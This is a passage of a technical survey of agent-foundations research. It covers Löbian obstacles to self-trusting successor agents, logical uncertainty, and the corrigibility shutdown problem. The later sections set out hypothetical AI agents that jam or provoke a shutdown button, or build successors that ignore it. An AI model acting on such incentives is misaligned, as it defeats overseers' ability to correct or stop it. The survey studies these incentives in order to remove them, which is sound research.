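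The agents themselves cannot interpret it this way. If the water program learns that another computer has proved φ in T, where φ does not mention κ, it can infer only "if κ > 0, then φ". The same condition appears when T proves that every Goodstein sequence provably reaches 0. So T has the other three properties on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's list only if κ > 0, which it cannot prove. This condition is useful in the button problem because a successor's proof that someone will press the button does not establish this for the parent when κ = 0, so the parent has to press it itself.

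### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote his paper after a MIRI workshop on reflection in logic in December 2013. He called Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions of endless chains clever but said they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. The criticism clearly applies to the guarded theories, which are not true of the ordinary numbers. It is less damaging to parametric polymorphism, whose axioms hold for every ordinary value of κ, although an agent uses κ as if it could subtract 1 from it forever.

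Weaver's own approach changes what licenses an action by adding a predicate, "is assertible", meant to apply to any sentence that has a perfect rational justification. The capture rule allows the step from A to "A is assertible". Under another rule, "A(n) for all n" is assertible exactly when each A(n) is. No rule leads back from "A is assertible" to A, and the logic does not assume "A or not-A" for sentences that contain the new predicate.

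These omissions make the system safe for self-reference. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by capture L is assertible, which L denies, so L does not hold. The usual next step is to conclude that L is not assertible, which would give a contradiction because that is what L says, but this step requires the missing rule.

Weaver adds the predicate to a base theory S, such as Peano arithmetic, along with an axiom that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also proves that its consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent, so it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. If S is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, nor that such a sentence is assertible, nor that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

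The agent then follows what Weaver calls the box rule. If a sentence A licenses some action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. Suppose the water program uses an assistant program that searches for proofs, and the assistant reports that it has proved a valve safe. Under the ordinary rule, the water program would have to go through the proof line by line, even though every line was already known to be correct. Under the box rule, it can open the valve immediately. The rule also handles a statement such as "either the valve is safe, or its safety is provable". Allowing any fixed number of layers of provability does not help there, because the agent cannot determine which half is true. And if each φ(n) is provable, then "φ(n) for all n" is assertible, which substitutes for the property that no consistent theory can have.

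So far the assistant only thinks. If it may also act, the parent must approve decisions without having seen them. Weaver considered this case much harder, and his solution uses an infinite list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly 1 greater than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, the second if it proves the same for κ₂, and so on. Knowing that the second agent will act adds one layer of assertibility to κ₂, which gives κ₁, so the first agent may activate the second. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy the whole list, since they would have to decrease forever, but the list is consistent because ordinary values satisfy any finite part of it.

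Weaver admitted that this solution was nonstandard as well, and he assumed without proof that his two theorems carry over to the larger system. The solution also seems open to the procrastination paradox. The argument requires only that the second agent act somehow, and activating a third agent counts as acting, so each agent in a chain could activate the next and none would press the button. Weaver's method works well for an agent that consults a trusted prover, but it is less useful than parametric polymorphism for an agent that builds a successor.

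### An implementation in a proof assistant

Fallenstein's construction, by then called model polymorphism, was the one that reached working software. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented it in HOL4, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that researchers who worked only on the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

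The work distinguishes outer HOL, the logic in which the proof assistant works, from inner HOL, a formal description of that logic written inside it. Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is an assignment of meanings to its symbols. To get from "true in the model" to "true", Fallenstein and Kumar had to build a model in which each inner term means the same as its outer counterpart. For example, the inner version of "x + 1" is a string of symbols, and they needed a theorem that its meaning in the model corresponds to the actual number x + 1. They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that produce such theorems automatically, starting with the smallest parts of a statement.

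MIRI reported that the most important difficulty that had not shown up in the theory came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object, such as numbers and lists. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with it by matching only the finitely many uses of a symbol that occur in the statement at hand.

Outer HOL needs a further assumption to prove that inner HOL has a model, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, as is also done in the descending theories. Outer HOL can then prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", but only for inner proofs that do not use the same assumption. A parent that assumes two such cardinals can trust a successor that assumes one, so the number of assumed cardinals again falls with each successor.

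They removed the countdown with the trick that Fallenstein had used for κ. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with any new version v, including a new replacement mechanism, once it has a suitable proof. Let Safe(t, v) mean that v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, one inside the other. The system installs v only if inner HOL proves:

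for all t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

From the existence of such a proof, outer HOL can conclude:

for all t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the successor's proof did. But if every permitted v is safe for t updates, the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. So C(t + 1) implies that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. This has the same form as the condition on v, so the next version can use the same argument. The programmers must still check separately that the first version behaves safely before any update.

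They must also accept C(t) for every t. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal is enough, which is much larger than an inaccessible one but familiar to set theorists. This assumption lets the system adopt a replacement mechanism that works on new principles. Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, could also replace its proof checker, but only with one that provably accepted nothing beyond what the old checker could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested that their method would let an extensible version of HOL adopt any checker that it could prove sound, even a stronger one.

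Their code proves the reflection principle for any property substituted for Safe. They did not build the operating system. Their next goal was to develop toy agents inside HOL that reason with model polymorphism. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, gave them a grant for this.

### The position in 2015

In January 2015, MIRI released Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, the fourth of six reports on its research agenda. The report reviewed this line of work, including model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Soares valued the proof-based models mainly for insights that might carry over to more realistic ones. This modest case for the work seems about right. Model polymorphism shows that an agent limited to proofs can approve an endless series of successors equal to itself if its goal is to stay safe from step to step, but it does not help an agent whose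 evidence falls short of proof.

A plain agent without such a device still fails in very simple cases. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a sequence of agents that can each continue, quit or explode. Ideally, they all continue indefinitely. Each agent goes through a list of actions paired with utilities, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that Peano arithmetic proves to be worth at least the listed amount. Like a Gödel machine, an agent can fail to trust the next one because it cannot rule out a spurious proof, here a proof that exploding is best.

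LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two other attempts from the period: a transfinite version of parametric polymorphism from May 2014 and an early draft on paraconsistent agents from April 2015. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. After 2015, the page lists no work on agents that act on proofs until Payor's in 2025.

### Löb-safe logics

One later attempt came from epistemic logic, which philosophers and game theorists use to describe what agents know and believe. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argued that Löb's theorem also applies to the most common epistemic logics once agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. The proof of the theorem then works for belief if the three facts about provability also hold for belief. The third becomes positive introspection, the principle that if an agent believes something,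 it believes that it believes it.

KD45, the standard logic of belief, contains all three and an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. That axiom implies "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the condition is false. The agent believes whatever the logic proves, so it believes this statement, and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this by giving up positive introspection. In one, an agent that believes φ need only consider it possible that it knows φ. In the other, which is weaker, what the agent knows must not rule out that it knows φ.

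Löb's theorem can no longer be derived in these logics, but their account of knowledge still leads to a version of an older problem, the knower paradox. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, M would be true, so the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know M, which means that M is true. This proves M, so by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, and it applies to both logics because Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must include self-referential sentences.

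The agents in the tiling problem also cannot drop introspection. Weaker introspection may suit a person who is unsure what they know, but a program that acts on proofs can read its own proofs.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In May 2025, James Payor returned to programs that act on proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor 2025). Payor considered a program that has to answer two kinds of question, whether it would like some chocolate and whether, given another program's source code, it would accept that program as its successor. The designers want it to take the chocolate and every chain of successors to keep taking it.

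A natural first definition calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (To make the definition precise, Payor expresses it in terms of all finite chains of successors.) The program, which we can call Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a successor Y whenever it can prove that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would have to prove:

for every Y, if □(Y is good), then Y is good.

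This is the Löbian obstacle again. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, the statement implies that T does not prove Y good, and therefore that T is consistent.

Payor's change is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good, in this same sense. Bot now accepts Y if it can prove that Y is good under the new definition. To accept its own copy, it has to prove:

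for every Y, if □(Y is good), then □(Y is good).

This is trivially true, so Bot accepts itself. In the earlier version, Bot had to prove that any proof its successors might find would be correct. Now it proves only that a safety proof will exist for each successor. The designers believe that T is sound, so they can accept the conclusion of each proof as true and infer that the whole chain will take the chocolate.

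The new Bot accepts its own copies, and Payor sketched a proof that it also accepts the first version and every successor the first version would have accepted. A commenter objected that Bot's self-referential definition might have many solutions, in which case Bot would reject programs built on a different solution. The commenter then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

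But Bot rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than for the safety proof itself. To accept it, Bot would need to infer "Y is provably good" from "it is provable that Y is provably good", and T does not allow that inference in general. Payor acknowledged that Bot has not learned to trust its own theory. The method works because the new definition adds a layer of provability where the program is about to search for a proof. Payor called the method brittle and thought that a better theory would produce such a layer without anyone designing it by hand. He also noted that a LessWrong user called Giles had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

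The example also depends on its goal, which requires each program to take the chocolate itself rather than leave the task to its successor. Under the corresponding definition for the button, a program would be good if it pressed the button or handed over to a provably good successor. A program that always waits and hands over to its own copy would then be good exactly if it were provably good. By Löb's theorem, it is provably good, so it meets the definition without ever pressing the button. Payor's device, like parametric polymorphism, therefore suits goals that every agent in the chain has to meet.

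A reader asked whether it might be enough for each generation to prove that the next will take the chocolate with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε shrinks so fast over the generations that the whole chain is still almost certain to succeed. Payor expected that logic could achieve whatever probabilities could here, once researchers had found some missing pieces. He also asked why an agent should trust the probability distribution.

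## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, 2012–2016

An agent that cannot prove a successor safe might still judge it very probably safe. To do so, it needs probabilities for mathematical statements, since a claim about what a program will do is a mathematical statement. People form such probabilities easily. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, although the digit is not random. Similarly, before trying any divisors, mathematicians might give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number.

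### Coherent probabilities

Ordinary probability theory does not allow these guesses. Take a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and a function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent if it meets two conditions:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent function P comes from spreading a total weight of 1 over the ways of labelling all sentences true or false without contradicting T. P(φ) is the weight of the labellings that make φ true. A theorem is true in all of them, so it has probability 1 however long its proof is. A coherent P can give "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a probability of 0.9, because Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes that sentence. It cannot give a claim about a digit of π a probability of 1/10, because a long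 enough calculation would settle the claim.

The usual argument for coherence is that someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Yuan considers this too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time. To find such bets, the bookmaker may need a proof that nobody has found. The seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime, and Frank Nelson Cole gave its two factors in 1903. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski repeats Gaifman's remark that Mersenne's belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1.

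Coherence also conflicts with the Vingean principle. A record of a program's run proves its output, so a coherent agent would know the output of every program that halts, including each decision of a much faster successor.

In fact, no program can compute a coherent P for a consistent theory that is able to trace computations. Suppose one could. Then someone could write a program D, containing a description of its own code, that works as follows:

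1. D computes P("D outputs 1").
2. If the result is above 1/2, D outputs 0. Otherwise, D outputs 1.

D outputs 0 if P("D outputs 1") is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. If D outputs 0, T proves this, so the probability is 0 and D would have to output 1. If D outputs 1, T proves that too, so the probability is 1 and D would have to output 0. Both cases are contradictory. A computable reasoner can at most revise its probabilities in stages so that they approach a coherent function in the limit.

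### Two priors over sentences

A prior is the assignment of probabilities a reasoner starts from before it has any evidence. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) looked for a prior that would let a reasoner learn general laws from their instances. They used Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of "φ(k) for all k" to be the limit of the probability of "φ(0), φ(1), … and φ(n)" as n grows. They also wanted possible statements to have a probability above 0, since evidence cannot raise a probability of 0.

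These two requirements conflict if every consistent statement counts as possible. "Some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic" is consistent with Peano arithmetic, but Peano arithmetic refutes it for each particular number, so Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0. Hutter and colleagues proved that some priors meet both Gaifman's condition and a weaker version of the second requirement, and that such priors learn in the limit.

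For arithmetic, no program's guesses can converge to a prior that fully meets Gaifman's condition. Peano arithmetic settles every individual calculation. The condition extends this to statements about all numbers, and then to statements with more quantifiers, until every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a program's guesses converged to these values, arithmetic could express "φ is true" as "from some stage on, the guesses for φ stay above 1/2". This would contradict Tarski's 1936 theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. After a MIRI workshop, Demski (2013) reported in the discussion thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* that the participants had decided the condition was "probably a bad idea".

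A program can approximate Demski's own prior, from 2012. The prior is defined by a process that builds a theory at random. The process draws sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The prior probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. The prior is coherent because the process eventually draws every provable sentence, and a provable sentence never contradicts the others. No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski's approximation searches for contradictions for a limited time and raises the limit with each random theory it builds.

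Until the approximation finds a proof of φ, it treats φ like any unprovable sentence and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. This is roughly what a bounded reasoner should do, but Demski pointed out that the probability of a general law does not go to 1 as more and more of its instances turn out true. In a note for MIRI, Jeremy Hahn described a different failure. If a reasoner learns that 90 per cent of the sentences φ(0), …, φ(N) are true, and nothing else about them, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9. Demski's prior does not seem to do this, because the process may draw φ(5) or its negation early on, and either is consistent with the percentage.

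### A probability function that describes itself

Trust between agents also requires a reasoner to have beliefs about its own beliefs. Under Tarski's theorem, a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth, because it would then contain the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz asked whether a language could instead describe the probabilities of its own sentences. Christiano had brought the idea to the four-person workshop of November 2012, where the participants spent most of the week proving that successive versions would not work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the version that survived as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

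They added a symbol P to the language of a theory, so that its sentences could mention probabilities. Let P(φ) be the actual probability of φ, and let P('φ') be the expression that stands for it inside a sentence. Ideally, P would know its own values exactly:

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) < 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", so by the other direction P(G) < 1.

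The reflection principle keeps only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to P('G') > 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3, which the reflection principle allows. P assigns probability 1 to P('G') lying between 0.299 and 0.301, or within any narrower interval around 0.3, but only 30 per cent probability to P('G') being below 0.3. The remaining uncertainty is entirely about differences smaller than any positive fraction.

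To prove that such a P exists for all sentences at once, the four authors started with any coherent function P′ and listed every true statement of the form "P′(φ) lies between a and b". They replaced P′ with the symbol P in each statement, then considered the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on the list. Any P′ that belongs to its own set satisfies the reflection principle.

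For G alone, this can be drawn as a graph with P′(G) on the horizontal axis and the permitted values of P(G) on the vertical axis. The only permitted value is 1 when P′(G) is below 0.3 and 0 when it is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted. The graph runs along the top, drops straight down at 0.3 and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal, where P(G) equals P′(G). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing in much more general spaces if each set of permitted values is non-empty and convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the graph has no missing edge points. The exact version of the principle fails because it removes the vertical part of the graph.

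The proof gives no way to compute P. Although P satisfies the reflection principle, it cannot assign probability 1 to the principle as a general statement, because doing so leads to a contradiction. An agent that used P could rely on its self-knowledge for one sentence at a time but could not assert that it has this knowledge in general.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probable belief

Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to systems of this kind. The corresponding theorem would state that if a system proves "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ", it proves φ. He refuted it with a simple example, assuming that the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that it can show that anything it has proved has a probability as close to 1 as one likes:

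1. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves not-F.
2. So it proves that P('not-F') is above 0.95.
3. So it proves that P('F') is below 0.05.
4. "P('F') ≥ 0.9" is therefore false, and a false condition implies anything. The system proves "if P('F') ≥ 0.9, then F".
5. But it does not prove F.

A reasoner whose probabilities add up knows that it does not find both F and not-F probable. But a consistent theory that proves not-F cannot rule out that it also proves F, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails in the probabilistic version, at the step from □A to □□A, because some precision is lost each time the system reasons about its own beliefs. The loss can be made as small as one likes, but the proof works only if it is zero, which it never is.

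This removed an obstacle but did not give the parent a reason to trust its successor. For actions it has not examined, the water program needs something like "if the successor gives Safe(b) a probability of at least 0.99, then b is probably safe". Armstrong's example covers only a sentence that the system has already refuted. The reflection principle doesn't provide this either, because it only makes P accurate about the probabilities it assigns, and such a P could still be badly wrong about the water supply. Armstrong also acknowledged that trusting future copies in this way would require a P that an agent could compute. A tiling theorem would also have to connect the probabilities to a rule for choosing actions. About a decade passed before anyone built such a theorem on his remark.

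### The Benford test

A computable P would need to assign sensible probabilities to statements before their proofs are found. Convergence in the limit doesn't ensure this, because a program can give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof, then switch to 1, and still converge. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed a test of how a reasoner guesses when it has no time to calculate.

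The test uses a sequence of rapidly growing powers of 3. The first is 3^3 = 27 and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But among all powers of 3, the proportion that start with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is Benford's law. For d = 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1 per cent. A power 3^k starts with 1 when the fractional part of its logarithm, k × log₁₀ 3, is below log₁₀ 2. Since log₁₀ 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

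A reasoner passes the test if, within a fixed time limit, it gives "the nth number in the sequence starts with 1" a probability that approaches 0.301 as n grows. The test depends on these particular powers of 3 following Benford's law, which Garrabrant and colleagues thought likely. They noted that another fast-growing sequence could be used instead.

A programmer could pass by simply writing 0.301 into the code, so they generalised the test to any sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. Suppose that a quick program W selects some of the sentences, and let r be the proportion of true ones among the first m it selects. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if, for some constant c and for every such W and m ≥ 3,

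|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits. This means that no short, quick program can pick out a subset that is true noticeably more or less often than p. Real coin flips would almost surely satisfy the condition. A reasoner passes the general test if its probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern.

Their algorithm passes by looking for a good reference class. For a given sentence, it considers each quick program X that picks out a class containing the sentence, and each quick program Y that narrows the class down while keeping the sentence in it. It counts the Q cases in the narrowed class that it has had time to settle, and finds the fraction F that are true. It then scores a candidate probability P by

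max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ).

A high score means the class is complicated, or a simple way of narrowing it gives a clearly different frequency. For each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score, then takes the highest of these scores over all Y. It outputs the P that minimizes this number. If a question belongs to a simple class in which 25 per cent of the answers have been yes, and no simple way of narrowing the class changes that figure, the output will be close to 0.25.

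The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its main theoretical weakness is that it assigns probabilities to sentences by their reference classes, without trying to respect the logical relations between them. An earlier version of the paper, by Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), showed that if φ is provable, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to φ, not-not-φ, not-not-not-not-φ and so on converge to 1. It left open whether these probabilities converge when φ is neither provable nor refutable, and whether any program could both pass the general test and converge to a coherent function.

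### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, started from the logical relations instead. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program gives φ at stage n. They considered sequences of sentences that another program can write down quickly, in time polynomial in n, and required three things:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
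- If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true for each n, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The third condition applies to a new trio of sentences at every stage, so the program cannot wait until it has found the proofs. Suppose a quick program lists theorems whose shortest proofs grow in length faster than exponentially. Each theorem φₙ and two copies of a contradiction form a trio with exactly one true member. The contradiction's probability approaches 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, long before anyone could check the proofs. The three conditions also imply that the probability of each fixed sentence converges and that the limits form a coherent function.

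To meet the conditions, they modified Demski's random theories so that the sentences come from randomly chosen programs. A program that lists only theorems has some fixed chance of being chosen on each draw, and there are 2ⁿ draws at stage n, so the process almost certainly chooses it eventually. Its sentences never conflict with a consistent theory. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* gives an incomplete argument that a prior of this type predicts observations less well than Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity.

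An inductively coherent program can still assign strange probabilities to the digits of π. Suppose that at stage n it considers ten sentences, one for each possible value of the 10ⁿth digit. Their probabilities must add up to nearly 1, but the three conditions allow the program to give 7 a probability of one half. The Benford algorithm would give each digit a probability of about 1/10 if the digits form irreducible patterns, but it has no general way to keep the probabilities of related sentences consistent.

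The two goals are compatible in this example, since ten frequencies of 1/10 add up to 1, but the methods were hard to combine. The Benford algorithm estimates one sentence at a time from the record of similar cases. The random theories decide many sentences together, but their probabilities depend on which programs the process happens to draw, and no step corrects them using that record. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in April 2016 that they did not know how to reconcile the two frameworks. In September, Garrabrant and four co-authors published logical induction, a single method that achieved both goals.

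## Corrigibility and the first shutdown models, 2010–2017

The water program still has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and more accurate probabilities only help it do so. An early attempt to remove this incentive dates from 2010, a year before Yudkowsky's first talk on the Löbian obstacle.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as a successful betrayal, disarming the explosives would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave them alone, and the person could still use them.

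Designers can arrange this without understanding the AI's utility function u. Let a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off, with a very high chance that they do. Consider all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be the AI's expected utility in the worlds where the explosives go off, and U₀ its expected utility in the others. Armstrong's correction leaves u unchanged where nothing explodes, and elsewhere replaces it with

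v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v over the worlds with an explosion is U₁ − U₁ + U₀, which is U₀. The AI therefore expects the same utility whether or not the explosion happens, and the probability of an explosion doesn't affect its decisions before X.

Designers could get similar behaviour by making the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. The LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against this, because a superintelligence might discover that its beliefs had been tampered with and might change them back. Changing the utility function leaves the AI's beliefs accurate. Armstrong still urged great care with an AI that rewrites itself. He expected it to keep the change unless it had a special reason to drop it, but admitted that this was not guaranteed.

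### Two lists of requirements

In October 2014, MIRI announced a paper that Armstrong had written with three of its researchers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used the title word for an agent that behaves in at least four ways:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
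- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, so any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

They rejected penalties for deception as a way to achieve this, comparing such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling unit to counteract the heater.

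They also doubted that uncertainty about values would be enough to make an agent corrigible. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies people. The programmers expect that they can correct any alarming behaviour by telling the agent they are dissatisfied. The agent would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist an attempt to switch it off so that it stopped drugging people. It would accept correction about what satisfies people, but not about its goal of maximising satisfaction.

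Since nobody could yet formalise the general idea, Soares and colleagues turned to the shutdown problem. They wanted a utility function U for an agent with a shutdown button that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
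4. It has an incentive to build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function.

This list is much narrower than the first. An agent could meet all five conditions and still lie to its programmers about anything unrelated to the button. Later writers differ on which list they treat as the paper's definition of corrigibility. Thorstad (2026) gives the first in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, and Nayebi (2025) gives the second in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Soares et al. (2015) meant the button only as a small model of correction, and did not expect engineers to rely on their formulas to attach one to a real agent.

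### Putting a price on shutdown

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o that reveals whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility function U_N is a first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function U_S rewards shutting down.

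The simplest way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Let c be the utility that U_S gives for shutting down. After a press, the agent shuts down as long as c is higher than the utility of carrying on. But c also affects what the agent does before the button is pressed.

Suppose that the water program expects a normal utility of 100 if it simply starts work, and that the programmers will then press the button with probability 0.5. It could instead jam the button, which wastes time worth 5 and lowers the probability to 0.1. Or it could alarm the programmers by opening valves at random, which also costs 5 and raises the probability to 0.9. If p is the probability of a press, each action has an expected utility of

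(1 − p) × normal utility + p × c.

For three values of c, this gives:

| First action | c = 50 | c = 100 | c = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 75 | 100 | 125 |
| Jam the button | 90.5 | 95.5 | 100.5 |
| Alarm the programmers | 54.5 | 99.5 | 144.5 |

The program jams the button when c, the value of shutdown, is 50 and provokes a press when c is 150. Soares and colleagues proved that, even if tampering itself lowers its utility, an agent will prefer to make a press less likely when c is low enough and more likely when c is high enough. The program behaves well only if c lies between 88.75 and 101.25. If tampering lowered its utility by 0.1 instead of 5, the range would shrink to between about 99.8 and 100.03.

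A value that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low. An agent that wants a shutdown but cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose until its programmers press it. (Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that designers can overcome this problem.)

Setting c to 100 works only while the program's prospects stay the same. If it finds a new reservoir and now expects 200 from normal operation, it again has a reason to prevent a shutdown worth 100. If its prospects worsen, it has a reason to cause one. The designers also may not know the right figure in advance, so the program itself has to keep adjusting the value of shutdown.

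### The indifference correction

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's method to do this. They defined U as

U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,
U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term is the normal utility the agent expects after a₁ if the button is not pressed. It compensates the agent for the utility it loses in a shutdown. The second term is the shutdown utility the agent expects if the button is pressed, and subtracting it stops the agent from seeking that utility.

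The result follows in three steps:

1. After a press, the agent has already taken a₁, so f(a₁) is a constant. The agent chooses whichever a₂ maximises U_S, and shuts down.
2. Before a press, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) from the cases with a press. By the definition of f, this equals E[U_N | no press; a₁], which is also what it expects from the cases without one.
3. If p is the probability of a press, the expected utility of a₁ is (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + p × E[U_N | no press; a₁]. The probability cancels out, leaving E[U_N | no press; a₁].

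In the table, starting work would now be worth 100 and each kind of tampering 95, whatever the value of c, so the water program starts work. It will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. An agent that acts over many steps needs a separate correction for every partial history, because its expectations change as it learns.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

The same cancellation removes the agent's reason to keep its shutdown mechanism. Suppose the water program is about to hand control to a new planner. It can write a planner that ignores the button, with a normal utility of 100, or spend slightly longer writing one that obeys the button, with a normal utility of 99.99. If the programmers press the button, U_S is 0 if the new planner stops and −1,000 if it keeps running.

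For the disobedient planner, f is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so the program's expected utility after a press is −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. For the obedient planner, it is 0 + 99.99 = 99.99. The program therefore builds the disobedient planner. Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference, because f fully offsets any penalty.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button. It may know that the software will ignore the button and still build it, whereas the tiling problem arises because a parent cannot prove that its successor is trustworthy. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists a desire to preserve the switch, even when the AI can modify itself, as the first requirement of a good design.

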